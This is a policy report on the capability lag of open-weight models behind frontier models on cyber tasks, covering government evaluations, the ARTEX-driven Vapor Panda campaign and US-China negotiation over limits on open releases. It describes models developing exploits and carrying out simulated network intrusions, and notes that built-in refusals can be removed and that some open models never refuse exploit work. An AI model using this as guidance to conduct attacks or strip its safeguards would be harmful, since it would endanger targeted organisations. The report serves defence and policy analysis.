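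*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only cyber abilities. It puts leading open-weight models' lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a single flaw, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

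The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has estimated how far two Chinese models trailed the frontier. In May, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind, performing about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. CAISI estimates each model's ability from the test questions it answers correctly, giving equal weight to cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed that model, released in June, level with a closed model from December 2025 overall and with one from February 2026 on cyber tasks, which are lags of about six and four months.

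The most recent figure is also for cyber abilities. Epoch AI's findings page, *Open-weight models*, reported on 16 October that GLM-5.3, then the top open model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

| Source | Date (2026) | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4-Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open models, general index | 4 months on average; 6 under a stricter rule |
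| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4-Pro trails American models vary with the test used. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models released about two months earlier. AISI estimated a lag of five months using short cyber tasks, and CAISI estimated eight months using a wider set of tests.

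Much of this difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and some test questions end up in training data. CAISI also used unpublished tests, including its own software test. V4-Pro solved 74% of the problems on a public software benchmark, compared with 79% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On CAISI's software test, the scores were 44% and 60%. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its four-month estimate may be too low.

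The field also matters, as CAISI's two results for GLM-5.2 show, and so does the length of the task. A model may be good at finding flaws but lose track of what it is doing in a long operation. AISI could not tell which weakness stopped GLM-5.2 on the simulated networks, and it gave those results less weight because it had only a few networks to test on.

All these estimates count from the date a company releases a closed model. Epoch notes that companies do not always release their most capable models, which also makes its estimate too short. For a restraint coalition, the relevant period starts when a laboratory first has a dangerous capability. If the laboratory keeps the model entirely to itself, Chinese companies can't distil it, so they may need longer to match it than they needed for models on sale.

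It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025, but Epoch's general estimate grew from three months to four, and Epoch's October cyber figure is at the upper end of AISI's range. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### What the joint test of Kimi K3 found

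UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which appeared on 23 July, found that K3 was better at cyberattacks than any earlier open model they had tested, but much worse than the leading American models.

One test measured how far the models got towards a working attack using each of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target machine, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

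The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 averaged 17 steps and the best American models 28.5, but K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They added that the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route to the end.

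These results show that publishing K3 did not give the public the strongest attack abilities then in existence. However, the testers switched off the American companies' safeguards to measure full ability. Ordinary customers of those companies get models that refuse some of this work, whereas K3's safeguards blocked none of the attempted attacks. For an attacker without special access, the practical difference between K3 and a closed American model may therefore be smaller than the difference in scores.

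CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 similarly found that the model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an exploit when given no malicious purpose. CAISI tested the model with its built-in refusals intact, but anyone who runs the weights can remove them.

### Running a model with two trillion parameters

A computer needs fast access to all of a model's weights to run it at a useful speed. Two trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up two terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compressed to a little over half a byte per parameter, as in Kimi K3's download, a model that size would still fill 14 such chips. A mixture-of-experts design doesn't help much with memory, because each piece of text may need different parameters, so they all have to stay loaded.

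The machine also needs memory for the text it is processing and very fast links between its chips. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 connected chips for K3, while the larger of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

The release of a very large model first helps organisations that own or can rent the hardware to run it: governments, big companies, cloud providers and well-funded criminal groups. A small hospital that wants to check its own systems has to wait until a cloud company hosts the model, and so does a lone attacker. Hosting comes quickly, as it did for K3. It also restores some control over users because hosts can turn customers away, though those customers can try another host.

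Hosted models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. If that still holds, large organisations get access to a capability after the release lag, and individuals with their own machines get it some months later.

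### What CrowdStrike's report shows about misuse

CrowdStrike reported that a hacking group it calls Vapor Panda and links to China targeted more than 200 organisations in the 11 days from 17 October 2026, including foreign ministries and telecommunications companies. The group used ARTEX, a program that lets AI models operate hacking tools, and ran it mainly on DeepSeek's model. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that about 140 of the organisations were compromised, though CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence in some of those cases. It had confirmed what the attackers did after breaking into nine organisations.

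The campaign is good evidence that AI speeds up attacks. A CrowdStrike executive said that a hacker working by hand types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could run more than 1,500. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes the company's view that such tools let "small teams" attack many targets at once. People still directed the work, with an operator giving the software instructions in Chinese.

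The ARTEX intrusions are weak evidence that open weights caused the harm. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the attackers used a second commercial model alongside DeepSeek's, which CrowdStrike could not identify, and that ARTEX can also connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The attackers may have paid for DeepSeek's own service instead of downloading its weights. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion tokens of input, which would have cost at most about $2,400 at the spring 2026 price of DeepSeek V4-Pro. It would have cost far less if much of the text was repeated, because DeepSeek charged under 1% of the normal rate for repeated text. A group with ties to China would also probably keep its access to Chinese models if companies stopped publishing them.

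To show that openness added to the harm, investigators would need to know whether the attackers ran the weights themselves, whether a hosted service would have refused them, and whether another model would have worked as well. Two findings make it plausible that openness will matter more. Google's threat researchers have seen several groups use ARTEX since late August, including extortionists, who are less likely than state hackers to have private sources of good models. In a study published on 29 October, Epoch used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but Firefox's users had not yet received them. An attacker could do this with any model of similar ability, but can do it without anyone watching by downloading GLM-5.3.

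Like published weights, ARTEX can't be recalled. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate.

### Commey's model of withholding

Commey's paper offers a way to reason about who gains from a release. Suppose a laboratory withholds a model that would give some actor a useful capability, worth *q*. The actor may still find a substitute by building one, stealing one, distilling a hosted model, buying access through a middleman or downloading a competitor's release. Commey assumes that it does so at a constant rate *λ* a year, so the average wait is 1/*λ* years. The chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). Release only helps an actor that would otherwise have nothing, so compared with withholding, it adds to the actor's expected capability at time *t*

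*q* × e^(−*λt*)

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, and 0.70 a year for the many small defenders who maintain software or protect their own networks. These rates imply average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, release adds 0.39*q* for the adversaries and 0.50*q* for the defenders. It helps the defenders more because the adversaries would more often have found another way by then.

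Commey himself says this result holds only within narrow limits. The rates are illustrative assumptions that nobody has measured. The comparison above also treats the model as equally useful to both sides. In his fuller calculations, Commey sets its usefulness at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, release helps adversaries more for about the first seven months and defenders more after that.

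His model also has a third group, opportunistic attackers, who have almost no chance of finding a substitute by themselves, so release gives them nearly the whole of *q*. Commey therefore does not conclude that release is generally better. When he adds up the harms and benefits using his baseline numbers, the best policy is to give selected defenders early access and publish later. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, ahead of keeping the model closed. But the ranking changes when he varies the numbers, and he warns against reading much into how often each policy ranks first.

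### Adding Chinese releases to the model

Commey's rates already cover foreign releases, so his model doesn't show how much difference Chinese releases make. A simple extension, which is not his, can illustrate it. The extension assumes that his rates cover every route except a Chinese release, and adds that route with an average wait of four months, the lag that Epoch measured. This wait corresponds to a rate of 3 per year. The rates of independent routes add, so the totals are 3.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 3.70 for defenders.

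| Actor | Denied after one year, no Chinese release | Denied after four months, with Chinese route | Denied after one year, with Chinese route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.39*q* | 0.27*q* | 0.02*q* |
| Small defenders | 0.50*q* | 0.29*q* | 0.02*q* |
| Opportunistic attackers with no other route | *q* | 0.37*q* | 0.05*q* |

After a year, withholding denies sophisticated adversaries almost nothing, about 0.02*q*. They wait about three months on average with the Chinese route, compared with nearly 13 without it. Opportunistic attackers gain the most from the Chinese route. After a year, withholding keeps only a twentieth of the capability from them, when it would otherwise have kept nearly all of it.

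The example's most important assumption is that the Chinese release is certain to come and will be good enough for the attacker's purpose. It also assumes that everyone can use the model on the day it appears, but many small defenders and opportunistic attackers could not use a two-trillion-parameter model that soon. They may have to wait until someone hosts it or releases a smaller version. The lag is based on models that were on sale, and could be longer for a model that a laboratory never sold.

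The constant rate is also artificial, because it makes a Chinese release as likely in the first week as in the eighth month. If the release came after exactly four months, withholding would deny the adversaries about 0.73*q* just before it and nothing afterwards. The average delay would still be about three and a half months. Commey's own rates probably include some Chinese releases, so the extension counts those twice, but this matters little because withholding would deny sophisticated adversaries only 0.05*q* after a year even if they had no other route.

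The assumption that a Chinese release is certain matters much more. If the chance of one ever coming were only 50%, withholding would deny sophisticated adversaries about 0.20*q* after a year, ten times as much. If a release were certain but took eight months on average, the figure would be about 0.09*q*. In this example, a coalition gains more from halving the chance of a Chinese release than from doubling the average wait for one.

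### When a few months are enough

A short delay can still help if defenders use it. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", in which organisations with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before similar abilities spread without safeguards. Some appear to have done so in 2026. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI describes a jump in disclosed software flaws after Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations, and takes this as a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale.

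Commey's model includes this kind of head start. Suppose selected defenders put a model to use at a rate *μ* a year, while adversaries look for a substitute at rate *λ*, and the capability becomes public at time *τ*. The chance that a defender is ready before either happens is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Commey's baseline *μ* is 2.5, so defenders take almost five months on average to prepare. If a Chinese release made the capability public after exactly four months, and adversaries gained it by other routes at his baseline rate of 0.95 a year, about half of defenders would be ready in time. If defenders needed only a month on average, about 91% would be ready. If they needed two years, as some hospitals or water companies might, only 13% would be.

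Chinese companies can create such a window themselves. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August because of the model's hacking ability, and used the time to test and strengthen its controls. With Commey's baseline rates, a two-week head start would give a selected defender only about a 9% chance of being ready. Two weeks could still be enough for a software company that has already received a report of a particular flaw.

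The delay also hurts defenders who are not on the list, because they get nothing until the release. When commercial models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Withholding every model of that strength would have removed this option. But Commey points out that emergency teams could keep a vetted, unpublished model on their own machines, or arrange for a closed provider to lift its safeguards for them in an emergency.

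### Capabilities that Chinese laboratories never release

Chinese companies may fail to reproduce a capability, or may reproduce it and choose not to release it. If more of them follow Tencent and Moonshot, which have weakened the attack skills of recent models, Chinese open models in 2027 could match American ones on general benchmarks and still lack the abilities that a coalition wants to withhold. The gap in general ability would then be a poor guide to the gap in those abilities.

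The protection would be incomplete, since users can retrain a model to restore abilities its developer has weakened. Xiaojian Li of Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that no method can completely remove the risk. But retraining takes skill, and the opportunistic attackers who gain most from a Chinese release are the least skilled.

Amodei expects defences in biology to take years, so whether a release ever happens matters much more than when. If no Chinese laboratory ever publishes the capability, restraint elsewhere keeps its full value against everyone who can't build or steal a substitute. The lag estimates are little help because they don't measure how much a model could help someone make a weapon. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

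## Whether Beijing would trade openness for concessions

No published record shows Beijing offering to limit open weights, or Washington asking it to. President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. Neither government has announced any commitment on open models. Either side may have raised the subject in private, but the best public evidence on whether a trade is possible is how the two governments have bargained over other issues.

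### What the summits settled on AI

The White House's fact sheet on the Beijing summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists aircraft, farm goods and rare earths, but not AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between the two governments.

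That meeting was the closest open models came to being a subject of negotiation. In a June 2026 article in The Wire China, the researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper cite American press reports that the leaders planned to discuss unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Neither government confirmed the list.

The US-China AI safety dialogue began in September. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described it as the first official bilateral talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also handles trade with China, led the US side. Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

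The summit's results were modest. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for reporting incidents. China's list of outcomes, published in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes both. Foreign Minister Wang Yi added that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*. Publishing a dangerous model could count as misuse or as an incident, but neither government has said so. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

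Accounts of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese summary promised only greater cooperation on AI. The next day Trump told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He was describing an intention and gave no details or dates, so BigGo Finance's report of an agreement probably overstates what happened.

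Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. But Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

By November, the governments had announced something on two of the three topics the press had listed in May. The incident channel could cover unexpected behaviour, and the military understanding covers autonomous weapons. The only statement on the third topic, open-source misuse, was Wang's general remark.

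### Why sceptics expect Beijing to refuse

Before the May summit, Chris McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. McGuire led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. His main evidence is the two governments' first AI dialogue, held in Geneva in 2024. By his account, Washington sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about controls on AI chips.

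McGuire took part in the policy he describes and gives an American version of events, but others also thought the meeting went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that it stalled, and they urge both governments to send senior officials and technical experts together next time.

McGuire concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology. If he is right, it will not sincerely discuss safety for its own sake. But by bringing up chips at a safety meeting, Beijing also showed what it wants, which suggests that it would limit openness in return for the right concessions.

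Second, McGuire expects Chinese leaders to see any limit on their AI as arms control. Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have claimed that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He also thinks they lack an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which frightened Washington and Moscow into their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing the following year.

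In 2024 the two governments agreed that a human, not an AI, would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. McGuire thought this was probably the only military use of AI on which they would accept such a limit. If Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding correctly, it covers all major military operations, and McGuire was too pessimistic. But a promise to keep a person involved does not limit how capable either country's systems can become, and nobody has said how to check it. The promise is therefore weak evidence that Beijing would accept a limit that slowed its companies.

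McGuire accepts that both countries want to prevent the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping a terrorist make a biological weapon. He doubts that Beijing will put this ahead of catching up. He therefore wants Washington to tighten export controls until the American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24, when Beijing might see limits on both countries as in its interest.

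That strategy could work against a restraint coalition in the meantime, because a chip shortage gives Chinese companies more reason to publish their models. But the pressure would also help the coalition somewhat, because the longer lag would give defenders more time.

### Why others see an opening

Loke and Casper think open models are an unusually promising subject for cooperation. Both governments endorse open models, and both would suffer if an open model caused a disaster. Even one with few victims could turn the public in both countries against all open models. Officials who want to keep open models therefore have a reason to agree on limits for the most dangerous ones.

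Chinese policy gives this argument some support. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-affiliated think tank tested 15 leading Chinese open coding models for misuse and other risks. A text published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that AI could give small groups or even individuals biological capabilities that were once confined to advanced state laboratories, and adds that this benefits neither China nor the United States.

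They also argue that if each government writes its own rules first, aligning them later will be harder, because companies and officials will have adapted to them. The draft export rules of October, which appeared four months after the article, illustrate the problem. In them, Chinese ministries defined dangerous technology largely by size, rank and national security, without an agreed American counterpart. The rules are still a draft, so an American proposal could influence them more easily than it could influence a law in force.

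Loke and Casper also argue that open models are easier to check than closed ones, because anyone can download and test them. This is true, but inspection after release can only show whether a country kept its promise. It can't prevent the harm if the country broke it.

A limit on publishing models would be easier to verify than a limit on developing them, because a company can train a forbidden model in secret but can't publish it in secret. McGuire says that any agreement with China on AI safety would be impossible to verify, which is a good objection to limits on training but a much weaker one to limits on release. Washington would still have trouble detecting a private transfer of weights to a friendly government or a hacking group. It would also need to determine who had uploaded a model anonymously and whether a leak was an accident.

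The paper proposes a technical working group rather than a trade of openness for chips. The group would begin with shared concerns, move on to common standards for high-risk open models, and perhaps later agree on capabilities that no published model should have. The case for cooperation depends on common interest, so it is strongest for the few models that would frighten Chinese officials too.

### Deals that link technology and trade

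Washington and Beijing have already exchanged concessions on technology restrictions. In late 2025 they ended a trade war with a deal that linked American export rules to China's controls on rare earths, metals that are essential to magnets and electronics and whose supply China dominates. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would end retaliation against American chip companies and "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals. In return, Washington postponed until 10 November 2026 a rule that would have extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

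This deal is evidence that Washington will bargain over export controls in some cases, and that Beijing answers pressure with pressure of its own, sometimes successfully.

But the two sides described their obligations differently. The Chinese statement, translated by Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter on Chinese politics, promised to suspend countermeasures for one year once the American suspension took effect, which is very different from eliminating them. By September 2026 American officials were complaining that rare-earth deliveries had fallen short, as ChinaTechNews reported in *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). China had bought the soybeans it promised but was behind on other farm goods. The governments extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027.

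When the U.S. Commerce Department restricted remote use of American chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The ministry could retaliate by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled later that month. These minerals are used in chips and military equipment. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls" but should hold off on new rare-earth limits, which would end the truce.

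The Board of Trade that Trump and Xi set up in May does not cover the hardest subjects. Its job is to manage commerce in "non-sensitive goods", which leaves chips, AI and export controls "outside the room", according to an article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

These deals also differ from the one a restraint coalition would want. In the rare-earth bargain, each government relaxed a restriction that hurt the other. A trade over open weights would require Beijing to add a restriction on its own companies while Washington relaxed one on its exports. ChinaTalk suggests that China's Commerce Ministry has been looking for new sources of leverage as other countries reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths. The ministry's October measures covered tunnel-boring machines, parts for dredging ships, solar manufacturing, biotechnology and drones as well as AI. A government that restricts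 exports to gain leverage expects to lift the restriction when it gets what it wants. If Beijing used the AI rules that way, Washington's concessions would lead to more open releases rather than fewer.

The fentanyl agreement is the closest precedent for Beijing agreeing to police Chinese exporters partly for another country's benefit in exchange for a concession. In 2025, China promised to halt exports to the United States of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and Washington cut its fentanyl tariff by ten percentage points. In September 2026, the two countries' leaders praised joint investigations that had led to dozens of arrests in both countries. The precedent is limited, though, because the chemicals mattered little to China's economy and not at all to its prestige.

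### Limits China has accepted on its own technology

China has also accepted binding limits in treaties. In 1997 it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit chemical plants. In 1991 it joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, after richer countries agreed to help developing countries pay to replace them. China later ended official production of CFCs, the best known of these chemicals.

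The Montreal Protocol is the more useful comparison, because China gave up a profitable technology, received money and extra time to do so, and later broke the rules. Scientists noticed an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China the following year. Chinese officials acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Other countries could detect the violation by measuring the air, without Beijing's permission, much as they could detect a forbidden model from its download page. But a model release would be harder to reverse, because the ozone layer can recover from a few years of cheating while a published model remains available.

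Fear and embarrassment have also led Beijing to act without a treaty or concessions from other countries. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had helped create gene-edited babies, a Chinese court imprisoned him, and legislators later made implanting edited embryos a crime. This suggests that a serious AI accident could change Chinese policy quickly.

Beijing has been much less willing to accept limits that would keep it in a weaker position. It has refused to cap its nuclear arsenal while the United States and Russia have far more warheads. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, they agreed only to continue discussing nuclear risks.

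A ceiling on open releases could resemble either group of cases. If it covered a narrow set of dangerous capabilities in every country, it would look like the chemical weapons ban. If it covered all strong Chinese models and left American companies free to sell theirs through APIs, Chinese officials would probably see it as another form of containment.

### The price of a deal

A trade is possible only if Washington would pay at least as much as Beijing would accept. Let *V* be what Beijing would lose by stopping a certain set of open releases, and *S* what it would gain in its own security from doing so. Let *G* be the value to Washington of stopping those releases, and *a* what it costs Washington to give Beijing one unit of benefit. A concession worth *x* to Beijing would satisfy both sides if

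*V* − *S* ≤ *x* ≤ *G* / *a*

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that *V* − *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *a* is 1.5. Any concession worth between 10 and 20 to Beijing would then leave both sides better off.

Distrust narrows that range. If Beijing sees only a chance *t* that the concession will last, and Washington sees only a chance *v* that Beijing will comply, the condition becomes

(*V* − *S*) / *t* ≤ *x* ≤ *v* × *G* / *a*

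If *t* is 0.6 and *v* is 0.7, Beijing now needs at least 16.7 and Washington will offer at most 14, so a deal that would have suited both fails. This assumes that each side delivers everything even if the other cheats. The two sides could reduce the risk by delivering in stages, each depending on the last.

*V* depends mostly on which releases a deal covers. Beijing would probably demand enormous concessions for stopping all open models. It would ask much less for stopping a few of the strongest, since Chinese officials discussed such limits in July without any foreign concessions. For models that mainly help people build weapons, *S* may be larger than *V*, in which case Beijing would gain from restricting them even with nothing in return.

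Beijing wants chips above all. According to McGuire, Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called American chip controls the biggest constraint on China's AI, and China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. But the chips Washington is willing to sell may be worth little to Beijing. Trump said after Shenzhen that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. Bessent said the most advanced chip available to China under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they built their own supply (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

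Better chips would be worth more to Beijing, but they would also be a bigger concession for Washington. Chinese companies could use them to train stronger models, and the Chinese military could use them too. If Beijing then broke its promise, the next model it let a company publish would be more dangerous than the one it had agreed to withhold.

Renting out computing power would be a safer concession than selling chips, because an American supplier can cut off a customer in a foreign data centre but can't recover a chip delivered to Shenzhen. API access is easier to control than published weights for the same reason. In return for restraint, Washington could offer the licences that its November rule requires, and revoke them after a forbidden release. No published account mentions such an offer, and Bessent has presented the limits on remote access as an achievement, so withdrawing them would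 be politically awkward.

Some concessions would be easy for Washington to make. It could promise not to sanction or ban Chinese models that met an agreed safety standard. Wang Yi said in September that the United States should treat Chinese companies fairly, and American startups that use these models would support such a promise. Washington could also accept the same limit for American open models. That would weaken Beijing's complaint that American rules are a form of containment, but the administration, which opposes global AI rules and promotes open models, would have to impose that limit on companies such as Meta and Nvidia.

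Beijing would have good reason to doubt that American concessions would last. The current truce runs for only weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has taken a harder line. Democrats won the November midterm elections, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press for strict chip controls when the new Congress meets in January. Trump has two years left in office and has changed his position within weeks. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails, but in November he promised joint ones, as outages in the United States led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

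Washington has similar doubts about Beijing, given the disputes over rare earths and farm purchases. Washington could at least see whether a Chinese company had published a model. Agreeing in advance on which models are dangerous would be harder. If Chinese officials said a new model fell below the limit and American testers disagreed, the model might be online before anyone settled the matter.

Some advisers would keep AI talks separate from trade. MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI dialogue to avoid export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, and to focus on cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. McGuire also wants chip controls kept out. Separating the subjects would protect technical talks from trade disputes, but it would also rule out the concession Beijing is most likely to want. In practice the two already overlap, since Bessent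 handles both and worked on the incident channel during the meetings that prepared the September summit.

### Smaller agreements

The governments could instead start with limits that do not affect most open models. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said they might start with something relatively easy to build trust. He was comparing farm trade with AI and chips, but some parts of AI policy are also easier to agree on than others.

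| Agreement | What Chinese companies could still publish | How close China's draft rules and practice come |
|---|---|---|
| Shared compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | Every model they have trained so far | The draft contains the same figure, as a trigger for an export licence |
| Testing before release | Any model that passes | Companies would have to file first, but the ministries have proposed no safety test |
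| Delay before publishing weights | Every model, some months later | The draft contains no waiting period; some companies have waited about two weeks |
| No offensive cyber abilities | Most models, with some skills removed | The draft would ban exports of some attack technologies |

The shared threshold would be the easiest to agree on and would achieve the least by itself. Trump has revoked the Biden order that used the figure, but California's AI law still uses it. Crossing the threshold would mean applying for an export licence in China, whereas in California it requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. No Chinese model has come near it yet, so an agreement based on it would not have covered Kimi K3. It would mainly give officials a common way to identify the models they need to discuss.

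Testing before release has the most diplomatic support. Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report from 10 November. Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary evaluations of high-risk models. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 showed that foreign testers can examine a Chinese model before its developer publishes the weights.

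An agreement on testing would have to settle what happens after a bad result. A test that can't delay a release warns defenders but doesn't keep the model from attackers. A compulsory test would fit easily into China's simplified licence, since companies would already have to file before publishing. Beijing and Washington probably wouldn't let each other's testers decide whether their companies may publish, but each government could test its own companies' models by a shared method and publish the results.

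A fixed delay would avoid much of that argument because officials would only have to agree on when a developer could publish a model, not on whether the model was dangerous. During a three-month delay, for example, the developer could sell access through its own servers while selected defenders used the model to repair their systems. At the baseline rates in Commey's model of withholding, a defender's chance of being ready before attackers had the capability would be about 9% with a two-week head start, about 42% with three months and about 60% with six months.

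Developers might not mind a delay in releasing weights, since each would keep all the revenue from a new model until then. A company that delayed alone could lose attention to a rival that published at once, but a rule for all Chinese companies would prevent this. Beijing would keep most of the diplomatic benefit, because foreign users would still get the weights. It would need a similar commitment from American developers of open models, or Chinese developers would lose customers to them during the delay.

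Excluding offensive cyber abilities is closest to what Beijing already proposes. Some Chinese and American companies also limit these abilities in their models, so an agreement could commit both governments to policies that they and their companies have begun to adopt for their own reasons.

The details would be hard to work out, because defenders need some of the same skills as attackers and users can retrain a published model. But negotiators could use tests like those the British and American institutes ran on Kimi K3, and set a limit on how far a published model may get in a simulated attack without human help.

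Biology is missing from the AI entries in China's draft, although both governments have said they worry about misuse by terrorists and criminals. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that one or two years of talks will produce several narrow measures rather than a single treaty, beginning with misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Chinese companies would lose few customers under a ban on publishing models that give substantial help with biological weapons, and the same ban on American companies would protect China, so Beijing might accept it without getting chips in return. Testers would first need a reliable way to measure that help, and would have to develop it without publishing instructions for making a weapon.
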